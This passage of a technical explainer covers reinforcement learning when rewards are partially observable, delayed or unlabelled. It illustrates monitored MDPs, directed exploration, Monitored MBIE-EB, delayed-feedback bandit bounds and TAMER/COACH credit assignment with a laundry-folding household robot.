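The second condition fails if, say, the owner never goes down to the cellar where the robot stores her wine. Standing the bottles upright might earn 1 or lose 1, and the robot could never observe any difference between the two cases. Parisi and colleagues call a problem *solvable* if a single policy is optimal in all the cases that the agent can't tell apart, so the wine makes this problem *unsolvable*. By their definition, a missing reward doesn't make a problem unsolvable if it can't affect the choice of policy, as with the unavoidable walk to the laundry basket.

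If the owner never scores anything, the problem is *hopeless*, and the robot can learn only about the monitor's own rewards. Between these extremes, it can learn from the rewards it sees. For such cases Parisi and colleagues propose the *minimax* policy, which is the best policy on the assumption that every reward the agent can never see is as low as possible. Under this policy, the robot would leave the wine alone if it knew of something else worthwhile to do.

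### Why optimism never presses the button

A reward model is useful only if the agent collects rewards to train it on. Optimistic methods already failed to ask for rewards when each query had a fixed cost, and an example with a button shows this failure clearly. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor with a small coin at the left end and a large one at the right. The agent starts near the small coin and can see what a coin is worth only if it has first pressed a button, which has a cost.

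An optimistic agent starts out assuming that both coins are very valuable. If it could see rewards, it would take the small coin, lower its estimate of that coin's value and try the other end. Without pressing the button, it can't see the reward, so its estimate stays high. Both coins continue to look equally good, the small one is closer, and pressing the button only adds a cost, so the agent keeps taking the small coin forever.

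Their remedy, *directed exploration*, separates the decision to explore from any estimate of reward. At each step the agent finds the combination of state and action that it has tried least often, counting environment and monitor together. It then computes

$$\beta_t = \frac{\log t}{N_t}$$

where $N_t$ is the number of times it has tried that combination. If $\beta_t$ is above a threshold, the agent heads for that combination. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimated value. To find its way, it learns a separate value function for each possible target, with a reward of 1 for reaching the target and 0 for anything else. The agent can always see this reward, because it knows where it is and what it did. Pressing the button with the monitor off is one of the combinations, so the agent eventually tries it.

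Since $\log t$ grows slowly, the share of time spent exploring shrinks towards zero, but the agent never stops exploring. The proof requires that the agent can reach any target within a bounded expected number of steps.

Parisi and colleagues compared directed exploration with five standard methods on eight small environments, testing each environment with fully visible rewards and with five kinds of monitor, over 100 runs. Directed exploration was the only method that found the optimal policy in the vast majority of runs across the monitors. Its advantage was not significant in River Swim, where a current keeps pushing the agent back.

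These tests scored the policy the agent learned and left out the query costs it incurred while learning. In an empty six-by-six grid with a query cost of 0.2, the agent saw about 7,500 rewards in 15,000 steps, so it incurred about 1,500 in query costs to learn the way to a coin worth 1. The experiments set the threshold at 0.01. At that setting, after 40,000 steps, the agent must have tried every combination about 1,060 times before it exploits. In one River Swim run of that length, it had tried the least-used combination 374 times, so it was still exploring. A household robot that explored this evenly would drop plates about as often as it put them away, and would keep asking a human about both.

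### Bonuses, pessimism and a second learner

Kazemipour and colleagues explore more selectively with an algorithm called *Monitored MBIE-EB*, short for model-based interval estimation with exploration bonus. The agent estimates how both processes work and plans with the estimates, adding a bonus for whatever it is unsure of. It values taking action $a$ in state $s$ at

$$\bar{R}^e + \bar{R}^m + \frac{w_1}{\sqrt{n_e}} + \frac{w_2}{\sqrt{n_m}} + \frac{w_3}{\sqrt{n_j}}$$

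plus the value of the states that may follow. $\bar{R}^e$ and $\bar{R}^m$ are the average rewards so far, and $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ are constants. The first bonus covers uncertainty about the environment reward, the second the monitor reward and the third what happens next. Each bonus shrinks as its count grows. $n_m$ is the number of times the agent has taken this monitor action in this monitor state, and $n_j$ is the number of times it has tried the full combination of environment and monitor. $n_e$ counts only the times the agent saw the environment reward, but it counts them in every monitor state. Ten scores for towels that the robot folded with its owner in the room therefore also reduce the bonus for folding towels while she is upstairs.

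If nobody ever shows the agent a reward, the bonus for that reward never shrinks, and the agent would keep going down to the cellar to try to get a score. The algorithm therefore assumes the lowest possible reward for anything it has never seen scored. But the agent then avoids work that the owner would score if the agent tried it often enough.

A second learner deals with this. In some episodes the agent ignores the task and tries to reveal rewards it has never seen. It values each attempt by the highest plausible chance that the attempt will succeed. After $n$ attempts that all ended in a blank, this chance is

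$$1 - e^{-b/n}$$

where $b$ sets how much confidence the designer wants. With $b = 3$, it is 26% after ten blanks and 3% after a hundred, so the agent gradually loses interest. (A further bonus favours combinations it has rarely tried.) In the experiments, the number of these episodes grew only with the logarithm of the total.

Kazemipour and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent's policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax policy's value at all but about

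$$\frac{|S|\,|A|\,H}{\varepsilon^3(1-\gamma)^5\rho}$$

time steps, leaving out constants and logarithms. $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of joint states and actions, $H$ is the maximum length of an episode, and $\rho$ is the smallest non-zero probability of seeing a reward. If the owner responds to one query in twenty instead of every one, the bound is twenty times larger. They also show that no algorithm can avoid this dependence on $\rho$ in general. The rest of the bound is too loose to plan with, since $\gamma = 0.99$ alone contributes a factor of ten billion, and for the experiments they tuned the constants by hand in each environment.

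On 48 benchmarks from the earlier work, Monitored MBIE-EB did better than directed exploration on 43 and about as well on the other five. Another test, Bottleneck, included cells whose reward of −10 was never visible. Monitored MBIE-EB learned to avoid those cells and reach the treasure, even when the monitor revealed the other rewards only 5% of the time it was on. Directed exploration kept visiting them, mainly because its reward model started from random guesses. Starting the model from pessimistic guesses prevents this failure, but directed exploration still learned more slowly with the more complicated monitors.

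Bottleneck also favors a pessimistic agent, because the hidden rewards were in fact the worst possible. If those cells had held something valuable, the same policy would have missed it. Kazemipour and colleagues accept this limitation in exchange for a guarantee.

An agent that knew in advance how the monitor worked needed about 30% fewer steps in Bottleneck. An owner who gives the robot her timetable may therefore save it many wasted questions.

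### Plants in an unwatched room

These methods keep a separate entry for every state, so the agent can't use a score for one towel to judge a slightly different towel. A neural network can generalize between similar states. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, tested this with a simulated robot that waters eight plants on a ten-by-ten grid. Watering a dry plant earns 1, watering a wet one loses 1, and spilling water on the floor loses 0.2. The task has more than $10^{21}$ states, far too many for a table.

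In the first experiment, the robot could ask to see its reward for a penalty of 0.2. With a neural reward model, it learned a nearly optimal policy and soon stopped asking. A version that treated unseen rewards as zero kept asking all the time, and one that ignored them kept asking whenever it watered a plant.

In the second experiment, the robot saw rewards only in the left half of the room. A tabular model could never learn what watering does on the right, so the problem is formally unsolvable. The neural model still predicted rewards equally well in both halves, with an error ratio of 1.004, and the robot watered both sides properly. The plants on the right looked like those on the left and had the same rewards, though the network had no way to check the rewards there.

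Mohammedalamen and Bowling then put four cacti in the unwatched half, with a reward of −1 for watering one. The robot watered them about as often as the plants, although its input distinguished the two. The researchers call this *overgeneralisation* and measure it by dividing the model's mean squared error on rewards the agent can't see by its mean squared error on rewards it can. Here the ratio was over two billion, mostly because the model had learned the watched half so well. Mistaking a reward of −1 for +1 gives a squared error of only 4, so the error on visible rewards must have been tiny. Good predictions where the owner is watching therefore don't show that the model predicts well elsewhere.

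For the last experiment they trained 500 reward models from different random starting points. The models agree about familiar plants but can disagree about new ones. A method called *k-of-N* repeatedly draws $N$ of the models and improves the policy against the average of the $k$ that rate it worst. The watched half now had both plants and cacti, and the unwatched half also had plants of five unfamiliar types. The table shows how often the robot watered the main groups, with the cautious policies given as multiples of the ordinary one:

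| Plant | Ordinary reward model, waterings per episode | 5-of-10 | 1-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, watched half | 3.28 | ×1.30 | ×1.29 |
| Familiar, unwatched half | 4.13 | ×1.17 | ×1.16 |
| Most-watered new type | 4.01 | ×0.20 | ×0.19 |
| Next most-watered new type | 0.10 | ×0.56 | ×0.41 |

The cautious robot watered the first new type about four-fifths less without neglecting the familiar plants. Almost all the benefit came from that one type, since the ordinary model rarely or never watered the other four. Its average of 4.01 was also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.81 to 8.02. The extra watering of familiar plants may come from using many models, which together tend to predict better than one. Caution can also be a mistake, because a new plant that needs water will dry out if the robot doesn't water it.

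### Truthful owners and visible moods

All these methods assume a truthful monitor, which shows the exact reward or nothing. Parisi and colleagues show how easily this assumption can fail in their three-state example. If the monitor limits every reward to the range from −1 to 1, a common practice in reinforcement learning, the bad loop appears to earn $1 - 1 = 0$, the same as the best one. Mohammedalamen and Bowling leave noisy and deliberately false rewards to future work.

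Random errors in the owner's scores do little harm if they average out, but errors that depend on the monitor state are worse. Suppose she takes 0.3 off every score when the robot calls her from upstairs, and it happens to ask about folding in thirds only at those times. Folding in thirds will then average 0.4 instead of 0.7, and folding in half, at 0.5, will look better. The reward model can't correct for this because it ignores the monitor state. Ignoring it is also what stops the robot from treating unseen spills as harmless.

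An owner can also mislead the robot without giving a false score. Suppose each fold passes or fails, and she comments only on failures. Every score the robot sees is then 0, so both folding methods average 0, even if folding in thirds passes 70% of the time and folding in halves passes 50%. She still meets the definition of a truthful monitor, since she shows either the true reward or nothing. But averaging the visible rewards, as the convergence proof does, gives the right answer only if whether she comments on a fold doesn't depend on how that fold turned out.

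The agent must also observe the monitor state. A robot can tell whether its owner is in the room, but it can't easily tell whether she is concentrating, and the interruption models of Horvitz and Apacible were often wrong. Parisi and colleagues note that the framework could be extended to hidden states, but their algorithms don't do so. One workaround is to treat her availability as random and assume that she answers, for example, 30% of queries. But busy periods last, and the formula $1 - e^{-b/n}$ treats every attempt as independent. Ten unanswered questions during one long phone call therefore count as ten separate failures, and the robot has much less reason to ask again, even if she will be free in an hour.

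## What a late reward does to learning

An owner on a long phone call may answer all ten of the robot's questions an hour later, but the monitored Markov decision process has no way to use late answers. Suppose instead that answers can arrive late, each with a label identifying the fold it scores. (Feedback without such labels raises a separate problem.) The robot then knows what every score was for and only has to cope with the delay.

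### A fixed delay leaves the best policy unchanged

Take the simplest case. Every reward arrives exactly $d$ steps late, the robot sees the state of the world at once, and the work never ends. If the robot discounts each reward from the step on which it arrives, its return is

$$\sum_t \gamma^{t+d} r_t = \gamma^d \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$$

Delaying every reward by $d$ steps multiplies every policy's return by the same factor, $\gamma^d$, so the best policy is still the best. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a delay of 50 steps, every return shrinks to 61% of its original value, and a policy that was 10% better than another is still 10% better. Random delays don't change the ranking either, as long as their distribution doesn't depend on what the robot does or how well it does it. The factor is then the average of $\gamma^D$ over the possible delays $D$.

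*Markov decision processes with delays and asynchronous cost collection* (Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht, 2003) builds on the idea that an agent may collect a cost at a later stage than the one that caused it, provided it discounts the cost properly. The paper uses this to convert a decision process with constant or random delays into one without delays, which differs from the original only in its number of states.

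Discounting rewards correctly matters more when queries have a cost. If the robot counts a query's cost when it sends the query but discounts the reward based on when it arrives, the delay shrinks rewards to 61% of their value but leaves query costs unchanged. A cost of 2 then has the same effect as a cost of 3.3 without the delay, so the robot asks too little. With the label, the robot can avoid this by discounting each reward based on the step of the action that earned it.

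### When a delay does change the best policy

An episode may end before the last rewards arrive. Suppose the robot has 100 steps to deal with a basket of laundry. If it sorts the basket first, it earns 0.2 a step for 50 steps and 1 a step for the next 50, or 60 in total. If it starts folding straight away, it earns 0.5 a step throughout, or 50 in total. If each reward arrives 50 steps late and the record closes at step 100, the robot receives only the rewards from the first half, which are 10 for sorting first and 25 for folding straight away. It therefore learns to fold straight away, which is the worse policy. The designer can fix this by keeping the record open for another 50 steps.

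Delays that depend on the action also distort the comparison between actions. Suppose folding in thirds earns 0.7 but the score takes 60 steps to arrive, while folding in halves earns 0.5 and the score takes 10. If each score is discounted according to when it arrives, thirds are worth 0.38 and halves 0.45. Penalties shrink in the same way, so the robot would come to prefer the mistakes that its owner takes longest to notice. Discounting according to when the action was taken also removes this problem.

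No choice of discounting helps if the robot sees the *state* late. When its camera images are five steps old, it has to move its arms without knowing where the shirt is now. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* describes the standard remedy of combining the last state the robot saw with every action it has chosen since into one larger state. With ten states, four actions and a delay of five steps, that makes $10 \times 4^5 = 10{,}240$ states. The thesis also proves that a longer delay of this kind lowers the best return any policy can reach, unless the world is fully predictable and the robot can work out the present from the past.

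A late reward can have a similar effect if the robot doesn't see everything that matters. If the cameras miss a stain on a shirt, a prompt low score would let the robot put the shirt back in the wash, but a score given in the evening would arrive after the shirt was in the drawer.

### Acting on old answers

Even when the best policy stays the same, the robot takes longer to find it. After $t$ towels it has scores for only the first $t - d$, so it keeps making mistakes that prompt scores would have corrected.

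Late rewards do little harm to learning in bandits whose rewards come from fixed distributions. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) proves this with a simple construction. It takes any bandit algorithm designed for immediate rewards and keeps a queue of late scores for each arm. When the algorithm picks an arm, it gets the next score in that arm's queue. If the queue is empty, the agent keeps playing that arm until a score arrives. All the scores for an arm, such as folding in thirds, come from the same distribution, so the algorithm learns as it would without the delay. The agent only has to play each arm some extra times, at most the largest number of scores ever outstanding for that arm at once.

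They also adapt UCB1, a standard optimistic algorithm, so that it computes its confidence bounds from whatever scores have arrived. With two arms and rewards between 0 and 1, its expected regret after $n$ rounds is at most

$$\Delta\left(\mathbb{E}[G^*] + 3.5\right) + \frac{8\ln n}{\Delta}$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the arms' average rewards and $G^*$ is the largest number of the worse arm's scores outstanding at any time. For two folding methods that differ by 0.2 and 10,000 towels, the bound is about 369 when every score arrives at once. A fixed delay of 50 towels adds at most $0.2 \times 50 = 10$, less than 3%. A delay of 500 adds 100.

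If the delays are random with a mean of 50, at most 50 scores are outstanding on average, but the peak can be higher. Joulani and colleagues' bound on the expected peak is about 112 over 10,000 rounds, which adds about 22 to the regret. A few extremely late answers do little damage because each is only one missing score among many.

Later work has tightened the penalty and extended it to other kinds of delay. Schlisselberg, Zhang and Mansour (2026), in *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay*, compare ordinary bandits with *linear* ones, in which a list of $n$ features describes each action and the average reward is a weighted sum of the features. A score for one kind of fold then tells the robot something about the others. Leaving out constants and logarithms, random delays add the following to regret:

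| What the delay depends on | Ordinary bandit | Linear bandit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither action nor reward | Mean delay | Mean delay |
| The action | Longest mean delay of any action | Longest mean delay of any action |
| The reward | Longest mean delay of any action | $\sqrt{n}$ times the longest mean delay |
| The delay is proportional to the loss | Mean delay of the best action | Maximum delay |

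When the delay depends on the reward, the scores that arrive early are a biased sample. Suppose the owner sends praise at once and saves her complaints for the evening. At noon, the robot has only passes for both methods. To be safe, it can calculate each method's average twice, counting the missing scores first as passes and then as failures, and rule out a method only if its higher average is below the other method's lower average.

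### When old answers go out of date

The queue works only if an old score is as useful as a new one. *Adversarial* models drop this assumption and let the rewards change in any way from round to round. As a mild example, an owner's standards might rise when she has guests. A score from noon may then be useless by three, and the 50 scores that haven't arrived yet may be the ones that matter.

For this case, Joulani and colleagues run several copies of the original algorithm. A copy that has made a choice waits for its score and does nothing else until the score arrives, while the other copies take their turns. With a fixed delay of $d$, this takes $d + 1$ copies, each of which learns from only one round in $d + 1$. If one copy has regret proportional to $\sqrt{n}$ over $n$ rounds, all of them together have regret proportional to

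$$(d+1)\sqrt{\frac{n}{d+1}} = \sqrt{(d+1)\,n}$$

A delay of 50 thus multiplies the bound by about 7, whereas with fixed distributions it added 10. Joulani and colleagues believed that this contrast was real but had no matching lower bounds for bandits. They did have one for the easier problem in which the agent eventually learns the reward of every arm. In that problem, an adversary can keep the rewards the same for $d + 1$ rounds at a time, so the agent finishes with each set of rewards before it receives any feedback about them.

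Running separate copies wastes information, and newer methods avoid doing so. *A Unified Analysis of Nonstochastic Delayed Feedback* (2023) splits the regret into a part caused by the delay and a part caused by seeing only the chosen action's result, so the two add instead of multiplying. In online convex optimisation, where the agent picks a point instead of an arm, *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (2026) separates the regret without delay from a *drift* term, which measures how far the agent's choices move while the feedback is delayed. An agent that changes its choices slowly loses little by acting on old information, but it also adapts slowly.

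### Late feedback in tasks with many steps

In a task with many steps, the agent usually learns from whole episodes. Howson, Pike-Burke and Filippi (2021), in *Optimism and Delays in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, study optimistic algorithms when the record of each episode reaches the learner a random number of episodes later. They consider updating the policy as soon as a record arrives and waiting until enough have accumulated. Either way, the delay adds a term to the regret that is proportional to the mean delay and, apart from logarithmic factors, doesn't grow with the number of episodes.

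The term can still be large because it also contains the numbers of states and actions and the length of an episode. With 20 states, 5 actions and 10 steps per episode, their product is 1,000, and the bound multiplies the mean delay by at least that. The agent may have to wait for feedback on each combination separately. But Howson and colleagues delay the states and actions as well as the rewards, and they assume the agent already knows the reward function. A household robot sees where the shirt went, so it can learn how the world works without waiting for its owner. The bound therefore probably overstates the robot's loss.

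When the rewards can change from episode to episode, the important quantity is the total delay $D$, the sum of the delays of all $K$ episodes. Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Mansour (2020), in *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Delayed Feedback*, gave the first results. Their regret grows like $\sqrt{K+D}$ if the agent eventually learns the costs of all actions, and like $(K+D)^{2/3}$ if it learns only the costs of the actions it took. Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Near-Optimal Regret for Adversarial MDP with Delayed Bandit Feedback*, brought the second case down to square roots of $K$ and $D$. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode, no algorithm can do better in general than about

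$$H\sqrt{SAK} + H\sqrt{D}$$

If every episode's feedback is $d$ episodes late, $D$ is about $dK$, and the two terms are equal when $d = SA$. With ten states and five actions, a delay of up to 50 episodes no more than doubles this bound. The same delay increases the bound by a smaller proportion when there are more states or actions.

Kulkarni, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing Feedback Delays to Non-Delayed Adversarial MDPs*, present the first algorithm whose regret matches this limit in $S$, $A$, $K$ and $D$ together, although it grows faster with $H$. Their method delays feedback on purpose. To evaluate a policy, an algorithm has to estimate how often that policy visits each state. Data from earlier episodes make this estimate unreliable, because they came from other policies and also shaped the present one. Freezing the policy to collect fresh data slows learning. Kulkarni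 and colleagues instead evaluate the policy of episode $k$ with data from later episodes, selected to resemble what the old policy would have produced. The algorithm keeps updating in the meantime and treats the estimate as delayed feedback. The delay adds regret of no higher order than the estimation errors do, and the main term grows with $\sqrt{S}$ instead of $S$, as it did in earlier methods.

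### Asking again while answers are pending

None of these bounds includes a query cost. When each query has a cost, a delay makes each answer less valuable and also makes the robot more likely to ask for too many.

In the earlier towel example, an answer shows which method is better and is worth 0.1 for every towel the robot folds after receiving it. With 40 towels left and a query cost of 2, the robot should ask if the answer comes at once. If the answer comes only after the robot has folded more than 20 of those towels, it is worth less than 2 and the robot shouldn't ask.

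Now suppose 150 towels remain and each answer takes 50 towels to arrive. An answer would help with the last 100, so it is worth 10, and the robot sends a query. No answer has arrived by the next towel, so the robot's beliefs haven't changed. The same calculation gives 9.9, and it asks again. It keeps asking for the next 50 towels, and even the last of these queries appears to be worth 5. But the first answer settles the question, so the other 50 queries cost 100 and provide no benefit.

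A query is *pending* from the time the robot sends it until the answer arrives. The robot's mistake was to ignore its pending query. It should estimate how much one more answer would add to the answers it is already waiting for. Here, another answer would add nothing once the first query is pending.

Real scores are noisy, so the pending answers may not be enough. The robot could pause its queries, keep folding, and decide whether to ask more once the answers arrive. This loses nothing during the 50-step pause, because no new query could have produced an answer by then. Afterwards, any further answers arrive up to 50 steps later than they would have without the pause. If a wrong choice loses at most 0.2 per step, the pause loses at most 10, compared with the 100 the robot might otherwise waste.

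In general, asking on can waste up to $cd$, and pausing can lose up to $\Delta d$, where $\Delta$ is the most the robot can lose per step. Let $p$ be the probability that the pending answers will settle the question. If they don't, assume that the robot would have needed all the extra answers anyway. It should then pause if $p\,c\,d > (1-p)\,\Delta\,d$, or

$$p > \frac{\Delta}{c+\Delta}$$

The delay cancels out, so it doesn't affect when the robot should pause. With a query cost of $c = 2$ and $\Delta = 0.2$, the robot should pause if there is more than a 9% chance that the answers it is already waiting for will be enough. With $c = 0.05$, that threshold rises to 80%, so the robot should usually keep asking.

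This comparison covers a single pause. If the robot needs ten scores and waits for each before requesting the next, it spends about 510 steps and may lose about 100. Asking about ten towels in a row and then waiting takes 60 steps and may lose 12, so the robot should first send as many queries as it is fairly sure to need. The comparison also assumes a constant query cost and a small loss per step. The robot has reason to ask now if its owner is about to leave the house, or if it is handling a hot pan, where one wrong step can lose far more than 0.2.

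Delay also makes a stopping rule that responds to the answers less useful. Fixed-N sets its number of queries in advance, so a delay doesn't increase it. Worth-it-Width stops when its confidence is high enough, but with a delay of 50 it may have sent 50 more queries before the answers that trigger the stop arrive. Clinical trials have the same difficulty. *Group sequential tests for delayed responses* (Hampson and Jennison, 2013) describes a stroke trial that measured patients 90 days after they entered. With 140 results in, the monitoring board recommended stopping recruitment, but another 89 patients had already entered and their records were incomplete.

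Hampson and Jennison design trials that allow from the start for patients whose results are still pending. In one example, a trial of fixed size needs 86 patients. A trial that can stop early needs about 69 on average, even though a sixth of its maximum number of patients are always awaiting results. The saving shrinks as the delay grows, but a quicker measurement that predicts the slow one can recover part of what is lost. For example, researchers can measure bone density after one year to help predict fractures over five. Similarly, a robot could use its owner's passing remark to help predict her considered score while it waits for it.

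A delay and a price per observation appear together in Chick, Forster and Pertile (2017), in *A Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Model of Sequential Experimentation with Delayed Response*. Their trial pays $c$ for each pair of patients, one on the new treatment and one on the old, and sees each result only after a further $\tau$ pairs have entered. At every point, dynamic programming compares the value of stopping and waiting for the pending results with the value of paying for one more pair. If the evidence so far is worth $n$ observations and $u$ more are pending, the pending ones will on average remove a share

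$$\frac{u}{n+u}$$

of the remaining variance. With ten scores in and 50 pending, that is 83%. Another 50 queries would raise it to 91%, at a cost of 100 if each query costs 2.

Their model doesn't determine when the robot should pause, because a trial can't resume recruiting once it has stopped. A robot can wait for its answers and then resume, so its best plan may be to stop earlier than the trial would. The rule for $p$ above is only a rough guide to when to pause, and it has no regret bound.

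The robot may also be able to withdraw a query. In *On Cost-Aware Designs for Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2025), a decision-maker who sees the cost of a test in advance can abandon it partway and incur only the cost accrued so far. If the robot has sent fifty questions to its owner's phone and her first answer settles the matter, it can delete the unread ones before they take any of her time. The robot's query cost should then include only the questions she reads.

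### Answers that arrive out of order

A robot that keeps plain averages ends up with the same numbers even if the owner scores the evening's towels before the morning's. Joulani and colleagues prove that shuffling the scores does no harm if the delays are independent of the scores. A robot that gives recent scores more weight should judge how recent a score is by when it folded the towel. Otherwise it will treat a score that arrives today for a towel folded last week as its most recent.

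### Lost answers

Suppose the owner forgets one question in five, regardless of how good the fold was. At a query cost of 2, the robot then pays 2.5 for each answer it gets. The mean delay is now infinite, so a bound based on the mean is useless. Schlisselberg and colleagues have a version for linear bandits that uses the time by which a share $q$ of the answers has arrived. Up to constants, regret is at most

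$$\sqrt{\frac{nT\log(kT)}{q}} + (\text{the longest such time for any action})$$

for $T$ rounds, $k$ actions and $n$ features. With $q = 0.8$, the first term is only 12% larger than it would be if every answer arrived. This holds for delays that don't depend on the reward.

A lost answer is a bigger problem for a robot that pauses its queries while it waits, because it could wait forever. The robot needs a deadline after which it treats a query as lost, such as the time by which 95% of past answers had arrived.

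Silence is harder to interpret if it depends on the result. An online shop hears from people who buy something after seeing an advertisement but never from those who decide against it. *Linear Bandits with Stochastic Delayed Feedback* (2018) models this with rewards of 0 or 1, of which only the 1s arrive. Silence may therefore mean a 0 or a 1 that is still on its way. The robot can correct for this if it knows how long news of a pass usually takes to arrive. Suppose 60% of passes reach it within an hour. If it has heard of passes for 30% of the towels it folded an hour ago, its best estimate of the pass rate is $0.3/0.6 = 50\%$. *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions* (2017) suggests that an agent can estimate these waiting times as it goes, without giving anything up, if they are the same for all actions.

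### One total for many actions

The owner may also score a whole load at once. If she gives 12.4 for a load with 12 towels folded in thirds and 8 in halves, the robot can't tell which method did better. If she then gives 11 for a load with 5 in thirds and 15 in halves, the robot can solve the two equations to get 0.7 per towel for thirds and 0.5 for halves. If the totals are noisy, the robot needs more loads, and it learns nothing about the difference if every load has the same mix. This is a linear bandit whose features are the numbers of towels folded each way.

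Asking for one total score can be better than asking for separate scores when the query cost is high. If the robot folds 20 towels in thirds, one accurate total gives it as much information about the average as 20 separate scores would, for a query cost of 2 instead of 40. The robot risks losing up to 4 in reward if folding in thirds turns out to be 0.2 worse per towel. However, few people can add up 20 judgements in their heads, and an overall impression of the pile may mostly reflect the towels on top.

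The reward for one action can also come in instalments, as when the owner approves of a folded shirt but later finds it creased when she puts it on. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* describes a bandit method for labelled instalments that arrive within a known maximum delay. The method counts missing instalments as zero in its estimate, then adds a margin for what may still come, so the robot doesn't give up on a way of folding just because part of the reward is late.

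## Matching late feedback to the action it was about

The methods for late rewards in the last section all rely on a label showing which fold a score is for. If the robot sends its owner a photograph of a shirt with its question, her answer comes with that label. But an owner who watches the robot work will often judge it before it asks. She presses a button or says "no", and the only clue to which action she meant is the time the signal arrived. By then the robot has moved its arms several more times, so praise for a good grip may reward the clumsy pull that followed.

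### Spreading the credit over recent steps

The standard remedy comes from *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009), which introduced the TAMER framework. A person watches the agent and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. The agent trains a model $\hat{H}(s,a)$ that predicts the person's signal for action $a$ in state $s$, and takes the action with the highest prediction. It doesn't add up future rewards, because Knox and Stone expect the person to take later effects into account. For example, an owner who sees the robot leave the freezer door ajar can object at once, hours before the food thaws.

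If the agent acts slowly, there is little to match. In the game Tetris, where it placed less than one piece per second, trainers could easily judge each placement. When several steps pass every second, TAMER assumes that each signal is about a single recent step. It gives each step a weight equal to the probability that it was the one the person meant. If $f(x)$ is the probability density of the person's delay, a step that began $t_i$ seconds before the signal and ended $t_{i-1}$ seconds before it gets the weight

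$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f(x)\,dx$$

The weights add up to 1. Knox and Stone set $f$ to zero below 0.2 seconds, on the assumption that nobody reacts faster.

Suppose every delay between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds is equally likely, so that $f$ is $1/0.6$ in that range. The robot takes four steps a second, and its owner presses the button just as a step ends:

| Step, in seconds before the press | Time within the possible range | Weight |
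|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

At 20 steps a second, the same press spreads evenly over 12 steps, each with a weight of 0.08, so it gives the robot very little information about any one movement.

TAMER compares the signal $h$ with the weighted average of its predictions,

$$\text{error} = h - \sum_i c_i\,\hat{H}(s_i, a_i)$$

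and corrects the model for each step in proportion to its weight. As with the totals for whole loads of laundry, many presses can separate two movements if the movements occur in different combinations. If a certain pull always follows a certain grip, no number of presses will show which of them the owner dislikes.

When the trainer gives no signal, TAMER does not update its model, because the trainer may have looked away or stopped. This avoids wrongly counting a missing reward as zero.

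Knox and Stone tested the weighting on Mountain Car, a simulated task in which a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The car acted about every 150 milliseconds, and they assumed feedback came 0.2 to 0.6 seconds late. Nineteen people trained it. Over 20 attempts, their agents did better on average than two versions of a standard algorithm that learned from a programmed reward. People could therefore train a fast-acting agent despite the delay, but the comparison doesn't show how much the weighting helped.

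### A wider window

In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced the simple model with a neural network that works from images of the screen. Their agent played the Atari game Bowling at about 20 steps a second. They assumed that every delay from 0.2 to 4 seconds was equally likely, so each signal covered 76 steps. Trainers gave a signal about every 25 steps, so about three signals covered a typical step. The program stored each signal with its steps and reused it many times. After 15 minutes of training, six of the nine trainers had an agent that bowled better than they did.

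Warnell and colleagues also tried a narrower delay distribution, which Knox and Stone had given as an example and which peaks at about 0.3 seconds. Agents trained with the wide window did better, probably because people waited to see how many pins fell, so their signals came two to four seconds after the throw. The wide window gives that period more than half of the weight, while the narrower distribution gives it only about 1%. Part of the delay was therefore time spent waiting to see the result, which faster reactions would not have shortened.

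A window of 76 steps probably works in Bowling because few of those steps matter. Once the ball is rolling, the player can only make it spin. A robot folding a shirt constantly makes movements that affect the result, and a four-second window would cover many of them.

Deep TAMER also computes the error differently. It moves each step's prediction towards the signal, by an amount that depends on the step's weight, while TAMER compares the signal with the average prediction over the window. Warnell and colleagues thought Deep TAMER's method better reflected the idea that a signal applies to individual steps. But it mixes feedback about neighbouring steps into each estimate. Suppose good moves deserve +1 and bad moves −1, they come in random order, and each signal is equally likely to be about either of the last two moves. Half the signals credited to a good move are then about its neighbour,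 and those average zero. The estimates settle at +0.5 and −0.5, whereas TAMER's average error is zero at the correct values of +1 and −1. The agent still chooses correctly here, because it only needs the better move to have the higher estimate.

### A fixed shift and a fading trace

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) took a different approach in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. Their algorithm, COACH, changes the policy directly and needs no model of the person's signals. They tested it on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, which chose an action every 33 milliseconds.

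COACH first moves each signal back by a fixed number of steps $d$. For the TurtleBot, $d$ was 6, or about 0.2 seconds. It then spreads the signal further back with an *eligibility trace*, a running record of recent actions in which older ones count for less:

$$e \leftarrow \lambda e + \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi(s_{t-d}, a_{t-d})}{\pi(s_{t-d}, a_{t-d})}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha f e$$

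$\theta$ is the policy's adjustable numbers, $f$ is the person's signal, and $\alpha$ sets the size of each change. The fraction is the direction to change $\theta$ to make that action more likely. Praise moves the policy in the direction of the trace, and criticism moves it the opposite way.

For ordinary signals of +1 and −1, $\lambda$ was 0.95, so an action's weight halved every 0.45 seconds. An action 0.8 seconds before the press counted 40% as much as one 0.2 seconds before it. The trainer could also give a signal of +4, which used a trace with $\lambda = 0.9999$, so the weights took nearly four minutes to halve. Since every behaviour took less than two minutes to train, this signal rewarded almost everything the robot had done in the session. By choosing a button, the trainer therefore also indicated roughly whether the feedback was about the last movement or the whole job.

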